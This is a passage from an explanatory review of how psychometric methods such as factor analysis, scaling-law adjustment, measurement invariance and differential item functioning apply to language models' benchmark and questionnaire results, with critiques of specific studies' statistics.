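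When the first component has only positive weights, every later one must have both positive and negative weights to be independent of it. The second component therefore describes relative strengths among models of equal general capability, and its negative weights don't show that Claude models were bad at mathematics. Epoch AI suggests that it reflects Anthropic's decision to concentrate on agentic coding. If so, this dimension comes from developers' priorities and has no counterpart in CHC theory.

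Epoch AI uses this result to compare two explanations of the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success on many unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Both explanations predict a large first component. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since heavy investment in coding didn't make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. The evidence is no stronger because, as Epoch AI says, the component is barely distinguishable from noise.

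Whole-benchmark scores can't show whether the items within a benchmark measure the same ability. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (*AI Cartography*, 2026) tested this using answers to individual items from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. The six benchmarks covered following instructions, mathematics, expert science questions, broad knowledge, reasoning about long stories, and a mixture of difficult tasks. Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of items and fitted six possible structures to each sample.

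Treating the benchmarks as unrelated abilities gave the worst fit, with an RMSEA of 0.09. A single general factor gave 0.06, and a bifactor model with one narrower factor per benchmark gave 0.05. A version that let the narrower factors correlate fitted best, at 0.04.

Predictions of held-back answers gave a different ranking. Hardy and colleagues scored these predictions by AUC, the probability that a structure rates a randomly chosen correct answer more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. The bifactor model scored 0.95 and the flexible version 0.77, which suggests that the extra flexibility had fitted noise. But the unrelated-abilities model also scored 0.95. Prediction therefore supports the bifactor model over the flexible version but not over the unrelated-abilities model, so the case for a general factor depends on how well it reproduces correlations between benchmarks.

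Hardy and colleagues also shuffled the items, so that each "benchmark" became a random mixture, and refitted the structures. The flexible ones still fitted well, so good fit is poor evidence that the benchmark names correspond to separate abilities. Some pairs of items were also related in ways that none of the six structures explained, possibly because they shared a format or were near-duplicates.

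Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions in eight subject areas. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, a Stanford course project, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson looked for separate abilities in 29 models' answers to 428 of the questions. They concluded that the subjects all measure one general reasoning factor.

The main figure behind this conclusion is an omega of 0.998, which Sharma and colleagues interpret as the general factor accounting for 99.8% of what the items share. But they calculated it from a model that allows only one factor, so no shared variance could go to any other:

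omega = (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²))

With 428 items, omega is high almost regardless of the loadings. If every loading were only 0.3, so that the factor explained 9% of each item's variance, omega would still be 0.98.

Their other evidence is more informative but still weak. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the main components of the items' answer patterns, compared with about 1.6% expected for random labels. Those components probably reflect mostly how difficult each question is, which leaves little for subjects to explain. Models' abilities in the four largest subjects also correlated 0.81 to 0.87 with their overall ability, but the measure of overall ability included the same questions. The results are consistent with a single factor but don't rule out distinct abilities in subjects such as mathematics and biology.

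### How the results compare with the human pattern

The general factor usually looks larger in models than in people. The table uses the earlier formula to calculate the minimum size of the first component, so that studies with different numbers of tests are easier to compare.

| Test-takers | Tests | Average correlation | First component | General factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, typical figures | 12 (for comparison) | 0.45–0.50 | at least 50–54% | 40–50% |
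| Models, Burnell and colleagues | 27 | 0.56 | at least 58% | not reported |
| Models, Ilić and Gignac | 12 | 0.73 | at least 75% | 66% |
| Models, Haznitrama and colleagues | 10 | about 0.75, implied by the factor | not reported | 75% |
| Models, Epoch AI | not stated | not reported | about 50% | not reported |

Krakauer's 90% for five benchmarks is higher still. But Epoch AI's figure is close to what a battery of tests given to people would produce, perhaps because its benchmarks range from video to office work. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores from the most similar models, which tends to make the data more regular and may even have inflated the figure.

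The variety of the tests also matters in the other studies. Ilić and Gignac's battery had no spatial tests, so they also compared it with only the verbal parts of the Wechsler intelligence scales, which correlate 0.55 to 0.60 in people. The earlier correction for measurement error raises these correlations to between about 0.7 and 0.8, close to the corrected 0.75 for models. With the reliability of 0.88 reported in the Wechsler manual, the human figure would be 0.63 to 0.68, modestly below the figure for models. Much of the apparent difference between people and models may therefore come from how varied the tests are.

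The broad abilities of CHC theory are harder to find than the general factor. Averaging Ilić and Gignac's correlations by proposed ability shows which of the four have tests that correlate strongly with one another. Where an ability is paired with itself, the entry is the average correlation among its three tests.

| | Fluid reasoning | Quantitative knowledge | Reading and writing | Domain knowledge |
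|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Quantitative knowledge | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Reading and writing | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Domain knowledge | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The fluid reasoning tests correlate most strongly with tests of domain knowledge, not with one another. If fluid reasoning were a distinct ability and these tests measured it, they should correlate more strongly with one another than with other tests. Correcting for measurement error widens the gap. The corrected correlations are about 0.61 among the reasoning tests and 0.81 between them and the knowledge tests.

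This fits the final model, which had no separate factor for fluid reasoning. Some psychologists would expect the same in people, because they consider fluid reasoning nearly identical to the general factor. Ilić and Gignac do not conclude that the two are nearly identical in language models, because their reasoning tests were too poor. HellaSwag's doubtful label is a large part of the problem, so the result reflects this battery more than it reflects reasoning in language models.

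Reading merged with knowledge, which is closer to the human pattern. Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which the two abilities correlated at 0.91. The test most strongly related to the general factor was a set of algebra and statistics questions, and arithmetic is also among the most strongly related tests in several human studies. These similarities are real but not very specific. For example, all three domain knowledge tests came from MMLU, so their shared format may have raised their correlations with one another and with the two history tests of reading.

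Burnell and colleagues' tasks grouped by label somewhat better. Both mathematics tasks and both tests of abstract patterns loaded highly on the reasoning factor. But so did a task of recognising toxic comments, which they had classed as comprehension, while two tests of deductive reasoning loaded only weakly on it. Their language modelling factor has no human counterpart, since human batteries don't score people on predicting the next piece of text.

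### Achievement or intelligence

Ilić and Gignac call their general factor "artificial general ability" because they doubt that it is intelligence. In earlier work, Gignac and Eva Szodorai defined artificial intelligence as a system's capacity to complete novel tasks. If a system does well because it has trained on similar material, they call that artificial achievement, which is closer to expertise. Most of the 12 tests would count as achievement tests for people too, since they cover subjects such as medicine, law, history and school mathematics.

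The psychologist Douglas Detterman raised a similar objection in 2011, after IBM's Watson, a program built to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, won the show. He proposed giving a computer a newly written set of IQ tests. In the easier version, its developers could add data and algorithms for the tests. In the harder version, the computer would have to organise the information itself, using only what it already contained.

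Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models partly meet the harder standard, because developers know not to train a model on the benchmarks used to evaluate it. But they leave the question open, noting that models often fail to generalise what they have learned and make mistakes that people easily avoid.

Better training text and a better ability to solve new problems could both produce a strong general factor, so more factor analysis of the same scores won't distinguish between them. A better test is whether the factor predicts success on problems unlike anything in the training data. Epoch AI proposes a similar check but points out that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing what it trained on.

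Haznitrama and colleagues made an early attempt at this with Raven-style matrix puzzles. Scores on the picture version correlated only 0.09 with models' average on standard benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that the general factor does little to predict performance on new problems. They tested only ten models, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.57 to 0.68. Models in the study also generally did worse with pictures than with text, so the scores may partly reflect how well each model processes images. They also wrote a program that generates new matrices from letters and other characters. Giving those to a few dozen unrelated models would test the general factor on unfamiliar problems without depending on vision.

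## Separating a general ability from model size, release date and shared training

Larger and newer models do better on nearly every test, so a general factor might reflect little more than size and release date. Researchers can check this by comparing models of similar size or release date, or by statistically controlling for both and seeing how much of the factor remains.

### Holding compute fixed

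Suppose that two tests correlate 0.80 across models, and that each correlates 0.85 with the logarithm of training compute (invented figures). Researchers use the logarithm because a tenfold increase in compute tends to have a similar effect whatever the starting amount. The partial correlation estimates how closely the tests would correlate among models with equal compute:

partial correlation = (*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

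Here *r* is the correlation between the two tests, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with compute. The product *ab* is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, which is the correlation that compute alone would produce. Compute leaves 1 − 0.7225 = 0.2775 of each test's variance unexplained, so the partial correlation is:

(0.80 − 0.7225) / 0.2775 = 0.28

Even this weak remainder could come from errors in the compute figures, which outsiders have to estimate for many models. Such errors lower the measured correlations with compute. If the figures had a reliability of 0.90, each test's true correlation with compute would be 0.85 / √0.90, or about 0.90. Its square is about 0.80, so compute would explain the entire correlation between the tests.

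Parameter count is easier to find than compute but a cruder measure of scale. If two models each have seven billion parameters, but one trains on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and the other on two trillion, the first uses 7.5 times as much compute. Holding only parameter count fixed therefore doesn't remove the full effect of compute. In Ilić and Gignac's data, parameter count explained only about a quarter of the variance in the general factor. If size affected scores only through that factor, holding it fixed would lower their average correlation only from 0.73 to about 0.67.

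Some abilities depend on size much more than others. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), the logarithm of parameter count explained 81% of the variance in models' stored factual knowledge but only about 50% in their linguistic competence. Size alone would make those two abilities correlate √(0.81 × 0.50), or 0.64. The link with size also seems moderate for one standard theory-of-mind test, in which a model must predict what someone with a false belief will do. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models and found that parameter count, amount of training text and instruction tuning together explained 44% of the variance in accuracy. Only parameter count had a clear effect of its own, with accuracy rising about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase. Adjusting for size would therefore remove more of the variance in a knowledge test than in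 this one, which could change which abilities appear to be related.

### Whether compute is a nuisance or the cause

Researchers disagree about whether to remove the effect of compute. The argument for removing it is that pooling small and large models, as described earlier, can create a large general factor even if abilities are unrelated among models of the same size. Psychologists compare children with others of the same age for the same reason.

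The argument against controlling for compute is that models acquire their abilities through training, and compute measures how much training they had. If more compute raises a general ability, which then raises every score, removing the effect of compute also removes most of the differences in that ability. If general ability depended on compute alone, every partial correlation between scores would be zero, even though the ability affected every score.

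Whether to hold compute fixed therefore depends on the claim.

| Claim | Hold compute fixed? |
|---|---|
| A high score on one test predicts a high score on another among models on a public list | No. The prediction is useful whatever produces it |
| Among models with equal compute, those that are better at one task are better at others | Yes. The claim is about models with equal compute |
| Something besides compute makes abilities go together | Yes. Otherwise the effect of compute may be mistaken for it |
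| Compute raises scores by raising one general ability | No. Compare how strongly compute affects each test instead |

If compute affects test scores only through one general ability, its correlation with each test should be proportional to that test's loading on the general factor. For example, a test with a loading of 0.9 should correlate one and a half times as strongly with compute as a test with a loading of 0.6. A large departure from this pattern would mean that compute also improves some abilities separately.

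### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, training text or compute. Developers usually fit one to several models that they have trained in the same way. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead combined public models from many families. They assumed that all models share a few underlying capabilities, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into them:

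capability = θ × log(compute) + ν

benchmark score = weighted sum of capabilities

θ and ν are the same for every model in a family. θ is the amount of capability the family gains from extra compute, and ν is its starting level. Ruan and colleagues used principal components as the capabilities and estimated compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

The main data covered 77 base models in 21 families and eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. Within families, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the linear fit explained more than 90% of its variance. This is weaker evidence for a straight line than it may seem, because many families contain only three to five sizes, and a gentle curve through so few points would also look nearly straight.

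If the result holds, general ability hardly varies within a family once compute is fixed. Models from different families can still differ at equal compute, because one developer may have better training text or methods than another. Any general factor that remains after adjusting for compute might therefore reflect the quality of developers' training text and methods.

Ruan and colleagues also show why removing the effect of compute can be a mistake. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they closely predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks that require a series of actions. They needed the common improvement with scale to make this forecast.

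### The structured capabilities model

In an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns objects that neither principal components nor ordinary factors separate a model's capabilities from its size. Principal components also treat measurement error as part of a capability. The thesis therefore joins a scaling law to a factor model, in what Kearns calls the structured capabilities model:

capability*ₖ* = *wₖ* × log(parameters) + remainder*ₖ*

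score*ᵢ* = Σ*ₖ* λ*ᵢₖ* × capability*ₖ* + error*ᵢ*

The weight *wₖ* is the effect of size on capability *k*, and λ*ᵢₖ* is the loading of test *i* on that capability. The remainder lets models of equal size differ in capability, and the error term covers whatever is specific to a test.

Scores level off near guessing and near full marks, so Kearns also transformed them. If *c* is the score expected from guessing, the transformed score is:

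log((score − *c*) / (1 − score))

On a test with two options, *c* is 0.5. Scores of 75%, 90% and 96% become 0, 1.39 and 2.44, so the rise from 90% to 96% counts about three-quarters as much as the rise from 75% to 90%.

Kearns analyzed 4,395 models' scores on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of puzzles that range from evaluating logical expressions to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between parts was 0.64. Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve of score against parameter count for each part and correlated the differences between the actual and fitted scores, which reduced the average to 0.48.

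By the earlier formula for the minimum size of a first component, the first component accounts for at least 51% of the variance after the adjustment, down from at least 66%. For 19 human tests with typical correlations, the minimum would be 48 to 53%. A large general dimension therefore remains, about as large as the human one. The comparison is rough because all 19 parts are multiple-choice tests from a single benchmark, and the remaining correlations still partly reflect differences in training text.

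Kearns also compared four five-factor models to see whether including size improved them. The last column gives the largest factors' shares of the variance that all five explain.

| Scores | Size included | RMSEA (lower is better) | Largest factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | no | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Raw | yes | 0.089 | – |
| Transformed | no | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | yes | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

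The table doesn't support Kearns's conclusion that size created the illusion of a dominant factor in the first row, or that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is best explained the same way. The dominant factor split up when Kearns transformed the scores, before size entered the model, and adding size then changed the shares by at most one percentage point. Even without the transformation, a dominant factor can disappear when an analyst rotates the factors differently.

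Adding size improved AIC and BIC, two measures of fit that penalise complexity. This shows that size helps to predict scores, which is not in dispute. The RMSEA became slightly worse. In the structured model, size can affect scores only through the five capabilities, but it probably also affects some puzzles in other ways, which would explain the worse fit.

The capabilities in this model also include the effect of size. Parameter count still explained 38 to 55% of the variance in the three largest. Testing for a general ability beyond size would require removing the effect of size from each of the five capabilities and correlating what remains.

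A second experiment gives more evidence about differences between models that size doesn't explain. Kearns left out one part of BBH at a time, estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the top fifth of scores on the missing part. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for parameter count alone. The structured model's advantage over principal components was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single part. But both methods did far better than parameter count, so scores on the other parts provide a good deal of information that size doesn't. Some of that information may be about narrower abilities, because both methods used five dimensions.

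### Allowing for training text and model family

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, used a statistical model in which each skill depends on a language model's number of parameters, its number of training tokens and an effect shared by its whole family. They fitted it to 285 language models and 12 benchmarks. The fit improved sharply up to three skills and levelled off after four, so they kept four and tied each to one benchmark.

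These results allow a version of the proportionality test. If parameters and training text both act through a single general ability, the ratio of their effects should be the same for every skill. The table converts Cai and colleagues' estimates into the effect of doubling either the parameters or the training text, starting from a billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Effects are in standard deviations of the family effect for each skill.

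| Skill | Benchmark | Doubling parameters | Doubling text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| Following instructions | IFEval | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| Logic and language puzzles | BBH | 0.45 | 0.31 | 1.5 |
| Common sense | HellaSwag | 0.58 | 0.27 | 2.2 |

More parameters help common sense about twice as much as more training text does, while for mathematics more text helps more. A single general ability couldn't produce both patterns, so scale must improve at least two partly separate abilities. But newer models tend to train on more text, and that text may also contain more mathematics, so the apparent effect of text quantity on MATH could be partly due to content.

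Model families that do better at one skill than their parameters and training text predict also tend to do better than predicted at others. These family effects correlated above 0.5 between BBH and MATH, between BBH and HellaSwag, and between HellaSwag and IFEval. These correlations are better evidence of a general dimension beyond scale than Kearns's, which were adjusted for parameters but not for training text.

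A correlation between skills doesn't show what caused it. A developer with cleaner text, better training methods or more practice on leaderboard tests could raise several skills at once. Shared ancestry among models also makes the estimates look more certain than they are. Cai and colleagues counted 170 families, but they treated a base model and its fine-tuned version as two families, so one strong base model could raise the scores of several.

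### Release date and the "fall" of the general factor

Krakauer adjusted for release date in data on 39 models and 14 benchmarks from February 2019 to December 2025. Only 42% of the scores were available, so the main analyses use few models. For the 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, removing the linear trend over time reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. For 22 models on four benchmarks, the share fell from 93% to 81%. All the correlations stayed positive in both cases.

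This result has two weaknesses. Progress may not have followed a straight line, and if scores on every test rose quickly in the same months, subtracting a straight line would leave a shared rise that looks like a general factor. Krakauer's adjustment also doesn't remove differences in size between models released at the same time, just as Kearns's doesn't remove differences in release date.

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analysed each period separately, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. The last column shows a correction explained below.

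| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component | Variance of second component, as printed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

Krakauer reads these figures as the rise and fall of a general factor. In the second period, developers all relied on larger networks and more text, so every ability improved together. Developers then began to specialise. In the last period, they trained models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 to work through long chains of reasoning before answering. On this reading, such models move ahead of the others on hard mathematics and science, and a second dimension appears that separates deep search from broad recall.

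The evidence for a second dimension is that the second component's variance exceeds 1, a common cut-off because a single standardised test has a variance of 1. But the printed values can't come from an ordinary correlation matrix. With four tests, the component variances must add up to 4. In the first period, the first component accounts for 79% of that, or 3.16, which leaves 0.84 for the other three combined, yet the printed value for the second component alone is 1.24.

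The likely cause is that Krakauer standardised the scores with a routine that divides by the number of models, *n*, but calculated correlations by dividing by *n* − 1. This inflates every component's variance by a factor of *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 1.5 for three models. Removing this inflation gives 0.24 and 0.42 for the two middle periods, which exactly match the values in his appendix and confirm the pattern. It also lowers the first period's second component to 0.83, below the cut-off. The percentages in the table are unaffected.

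The last period's value is still above 1 after correction, at 1.41, but this means very little with four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so their scores produce at most three components with any variance. These must share a total of 4, an average of 1.33 each, so even four unrelated tests could easily give a second component above 1. Krakauer acknowledges that the data can't confirm a second factor, and the parallel analyses in his appendix found none in any of the seven sets of models large enough to test.

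The correlations are just as uncertain. A correlation of 0.43 across four unrelated models has a 95% interval from about −0.91 to 0.98. The interval is 0.53 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.90 across eight models, and −0.05 to 0.96 for 0.73 across seven. The apparent fall between the two middle periods could therefore be due to chance.

The timing is also a problem for the explanation based on reasoning training, because the first component had already shrunk from 92% to 80% by the third period, before o1 and R1 appeared. Krakauer attributes that earlier fall to other kinds of specialisation, so the argument that reasoning training shrank the component rests on the last four models.

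The ceiling effect described earlier could also explain part of the decline, because average performance on the five-benchmark set rose from 59% in the second period to 80% in the third.

Krakauer reports further evidence of specialisation. After he subtracted the first component from the scores on five tests, the ten correlations between the leftover scores averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. He interprets this as trade-offs, such as between knowledge and writing code. But the subtraction forces the average to be negative. The five tests had almost equal weights on the first component, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to nearly zero, and a model that is above zero on one test has to be below it on others. If the leftover scores vary equally on all five tests, their average correlation must be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

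The groupings among the leftovers may still be real. MATH grouped with GPQA, a set of expert science questions, and GSM8K grouped with HumanEval. The same two pairs had the highest correlations after Krakauer removed the trend over time, at 0.86 and 0.90, while GSM8K and GPQA had the lowest, at 0.47. This would fit a general factor with two narrower factors beneath it, but 19 models are too few to establish that.

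Krakauer's evidence for a general factor is stronger than his evidence for its decline. In both middle periods, the first component was much larger than chance would produce, even though release dates within a period differed by a year or less. His data don't settle whether reasoning training has since weakened the general factor. Testing this would require several dozen models from separate families, some with reasoning training and some without, and tests that none of them has nearly mastered.

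### Checks before accepting a general factor

A reader who sees a claim that models have a general ability beyond size and date should look for correlations within and between model families, as recommended earlier, and also check the following:

- **What did the study adjust for?** It should report correlations before and after the adjustment, and adjust for compute and release date together. If it used parameter count because compute was unknown, some of the remaining factor is probably still due to scale.
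- **Did the adjustment allow for curves?** Scores often follow an S-shape as models grow. A straight line leaves part of the effect of size in every test, and this can pass for a general ability.
- **Does the factor predict anything new?** It should predict scores on unfamiliar tests, for models that the analyst held back, better than compute and date do.
- **Are the periods comparable?** A claim that the factor has grown or shrunk needs the same tests, a similar spread of scores and enough unrelated models in every period. If one period has four models, its components can't show a change.

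## Giving humans and models the same test and comparing the structure

Studies such as Ilić and Gignac's compare models' benchmark results with people's results on different tests. When people and models take the same test, researchers can check whether each item measures the same thing in both groups.

### Measurement invariance, one level at a time

This check uses the factor model from earlier with one extra term:

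score = intercept + loading × construct + error

The intercept is the expected score of a test-taker whose level on the construct is zero, and analysts usually set zero at the average of a reference group. Measurement invariance means that people and models with the same level of the construct have the same distribution of scores. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) treats invariance as a necessary condition for comparing the two groups' scores. Researchers usually test for it in three steps, each stricter than the one before.

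| Level | What must match | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The items fall into the same groups | Which constructs the test distinguishes in each group |
| Metric | The loadings match as well | How much test-takers differ on a construct, and how constructs relate to one another |
| Scalar | The intercepts match as well | Average levels of the construct |

Suppose, hypothetically, a person's expected score on a number series test is 50 + 10 × ability, with ability in standard deviations from the human average. If the formula for models is 50 + 5 × ability, the loadings differ. A five-point gap then means half a standard deviation of ability between two people, but a full standard deviation between two models.

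Now suppose that the formula for models is 65 + 10 × ability, because every model has memorised some of the answers. The loadings match, so differences in ability are comparable. But a model of average human ability scores 65, the same as a person 1.5 standard deviations above average, so it would be wrong to report that the model reasons better than 93% of people.

The claim that reasoning and working memory are related in models as they are in people requires only the first two levels, because a bonus that is the same for every model changes the intercept but not the correlations. Any claim that a model has more or less of an ability than people requires all three.

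Invariance can also fail between models. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Training a model on law to raise its accuracy there by ten percentage points adds about 1.3 points to its overall score, while the same gain in chemistry adds 0.2. They think it absurd to say that the law training raised the model's general intelligence. In terms of the equation, the training raised the intercepts of the law questions for that model alone, so its total score is no longer comparable with other models' totals.

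To test whether loadings are equal in humans and language models, analysts fit the factor model to both groups twice, once with the loadings free to differ and once with them forced to be equal. If the second version fits much worse, the loadings differ. Even large differences can go undetected when the sample includes few unrelated language models, so a study of ten language models that finds no significant difference has not shown that the loadings are equal.

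### A personality item in people and in GPT-4

Sühr and colleagues illustrate the problem with an item from the Big Five Inventory-2, a questionnaire on five broad personality traits. Respondents rate how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained 36% of the variance in the answers. When Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6%. None of the item's loadings on the five traits reached 0.3 for GPT-4, a common minimum, and Sühr and colleagues conclude that the item cannot measure the model's personality.

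That may be right, but the drop from 0.60 to 0.25 is weaker evidence than it looks. The 100 test-takers were runs of a single model and differed only through randomness in its word choice. All 100 runs gave the same answer on 18 of the 60 items. Both loadings are standardised, so they depend on how much the test-takers differ, just as correlations do under range restriction.

In people, the trait contributes 0.36 to the item's variance and everything else contributes 0.64. Suppose that the item works in exactly the same way in GPT-4, but that its runs vary only 0.34 times as much in open-mindedness as people do. The trait's contribution falls to 0.36 × 0.34², or about 0.042, and the standardised loading becomes:

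√(0.042 / (0.042 + 0.64)) = 0.25

Limited variation can therefore produce the whole drop without any change in how the item works. But it doesn't explain why the item's loading on negative emotionality was about the same in GPT-4 (0.24) as in people (0.22), since that loading should also have shrunk if the runs varied little on that trait. An earlier study by the same group, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), created more variation by assigning personas or randomising the first answer, and invariance failed there too.

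### Differential item functioning on ability tests

Most ability test items are scored as right or wrong, so researchers compare people's and models' chances of answering correctly. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people and models of equal ability have different chances of solving it. Test publishers use DIF to find items that are unfair to some group, such as mathematics problems that second-language speakers get wrong because the English is complicated.

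Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied the method to chatbots with this equation:

log(odds of a correct answer) = b₀ + b₁ × rest score + b₂ × group + b₃ × rest score × group

The odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The rest score is the number of other items the test-taker got right, and it stands in for ability. Group is 0 for people and 1 for chatbots.

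Suppose that, among test-takers who got 15 of the other items right, 80% of the people but only 50% of the chatbots solve the item. The odds of solving it are then 4 for people and 1 for chatbots. If the ratio of these odds is the same at every level of ability, b₃ is zero and b₂ is log(1/4), or −1.39. A nonzero b₂ corresponds to a difference in intercepts. If b₃ is not zero, the item separates strong from weak test-takers more sharply in one group, which corresponds to a difference in loadings.

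Zeinfeld and colleagues gave six chatbots a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken, and the 40 quantitative items of a university entrance exam that more than 4,800 people had taken. Each chatbot took each test 20 times. The chatbots included an older and a newer version from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The newer ones were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

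The method flagged ten of the 22 chemistry items and ten of the 40 quantitative ones. Chatbots did better than equally able people on ten of these 20 items and worse on the other ten. Average chemistry scores were close, at 71% for students and 76% for chatbots, but the two groups did well on different items.

| Chemistry item | What it involves | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|---|
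| 17 | Conservation of matter in an experiment | 48% | 98% |
| 16 | Tracking concentration as a solution changes | 43% | 92% |
| 12 | What salt consists of, and what happens when it dissolves | 56% | 87% |
| 6 | Interpreting a diagram that leaves out the solvent | 92% | 48% |
| 14 | A calculation from gas volume to mass in several steps | 83% | 46% |
| 15 | A related calculation that depends on careful reading | 78% | 37% |

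Two chemistry experts thought the chatbots did well on items where students often hold a misconception, and badly on diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. The experts knew which group each item favoured before they explained why, and they did not examine the unflagged items, so their explanations are plausible but still need testing. Item 16 also involves several steps, but it strongly favoured the chatbots.

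Zeinfeld and colleagues also tried a second method, Mantel-Haenszel, which compares the groups within bands of similar ability. It flagged 17 chemistry items and 29 quantitative ones, including all 20 that the first method flagged. They regard it as too noisy, partly because the two methods disagreed about which group some items favoured. But the published lists show opposite directions for all 20 shared items, and noise would not reverse them all, so one method's labels are probably the wrong way round. The first method's directions are safer to use because they match the raw scores on all ten chemistry items.

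### How much the flagged items prove

To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of people and repeated the analysis 50 times. The first method never flagged a quantitative item. In chemistry, it repeatedly flagged only three items, all hardly related to the rest of the test, and Zeinfeld and colleagues recommend excluding such items. One of the three was also among the ten flagged for chatbots.

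This control has a weakness, because random people answer independently, whereas the 120 sets of chatbot answers came from only six models. If 70% of equally able students can solve an item, the chance that no more than two in a random group of six can solve it is about 7%. If each of those six took the test 20 times and gave much the same answers, the result would look like a large gap across 120 test-takers. On a 22-item test, we would expect this to happen by chance on one or two items. A stricter control would use six people at a time and count each of them 20 times.

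Matching on the rest score creates another difficulty, because DIF measures only relative advantages. Suppose that a model has memorised the answers to ten of a test's 20 items and can solve half of the other ten. It scores 15. Students who score 15 solve about 75% of both sets of items, so the model appears to have an advantage on the memorised items and a disadvantage on the rest. The disadvantage appears only because the analysis matches the model with students who are better at the subject. The analysis therefore shows that the pattern across items differs between the groups, but can't show which items reflect the model's true ability.

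A flagged item isn't necessarily a bad one, either. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF between groups of students from the wording of 42,180 school test items. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose. Similarly, a chemistry test may deliberately cover both diagrams and calculations. If students who are good at one tend to be good at the other, a single chemistry score describes them well, but it describes chatbots badly if the two skills are only weakly correlated among chatbots.

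Researchers who use models as stand-ins for students have made a looser comparison based on item difficulty. According to Zhou and colleagues, models often preserve much of the human order from easy to hard, though how well they do so varies between subjects and tests. The difficulty values can be far off, as in one case where the typical error was 1.90 on items whose difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2. If those difficulties were evenly spread, guessing zero for every item would give an error of about 1.15.

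Part of such an error may reflect ability. Strong models score at the 95th to 99th percentile of students on some US school tests, so every item looks easier for them. Invariance allows a uniform shift like this, but it doesn't allow the order of the items to change, except through sampling error. Agreement about difficulty also doesn't test the loadings. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) notes that a hard item doesn't necessarily separate strong test-takers from weak ones.

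### What personality questionnaires show

Research on invariance in models covers personality far more than ability, and its results are mostly negative. An early example, *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024), compared people with three models on two questionnaires. It concluded that the questionnaires did not measure similar constructs in people and models, and that the constructs might not exist in models.

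One reason is that models often agree with statements regardless of their content. Questionnaires usually include reversed items, so an outgoing person should agree with "I am talkative" and disagree with "I am quiet". *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three models tended to agree with both kinds of item, by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. Their answers also lacked the five groups of related items found in people's answers, and the human factor model fitted them badly even where reliability seemed good.

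A model that tends to agree with test items can appear to have a personality profile even if its answers don't depend on what the items say. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to every item. Reversed items are scored backwards, so a 4 on one of them becomes a 2. The model then averages 3 on a scale with equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items, but 3.6 on a scale with eight ordinary items and two reversed ones. It appears to have more of one trait than another only because the scales have different proportions of reversed items. Both scores also fall within the human range that Sühr and colleagues cite, where a sample of people had averages from 2.89 to 3.66 on the five traits, so similar averages are poor evidence that models and people share a trait.

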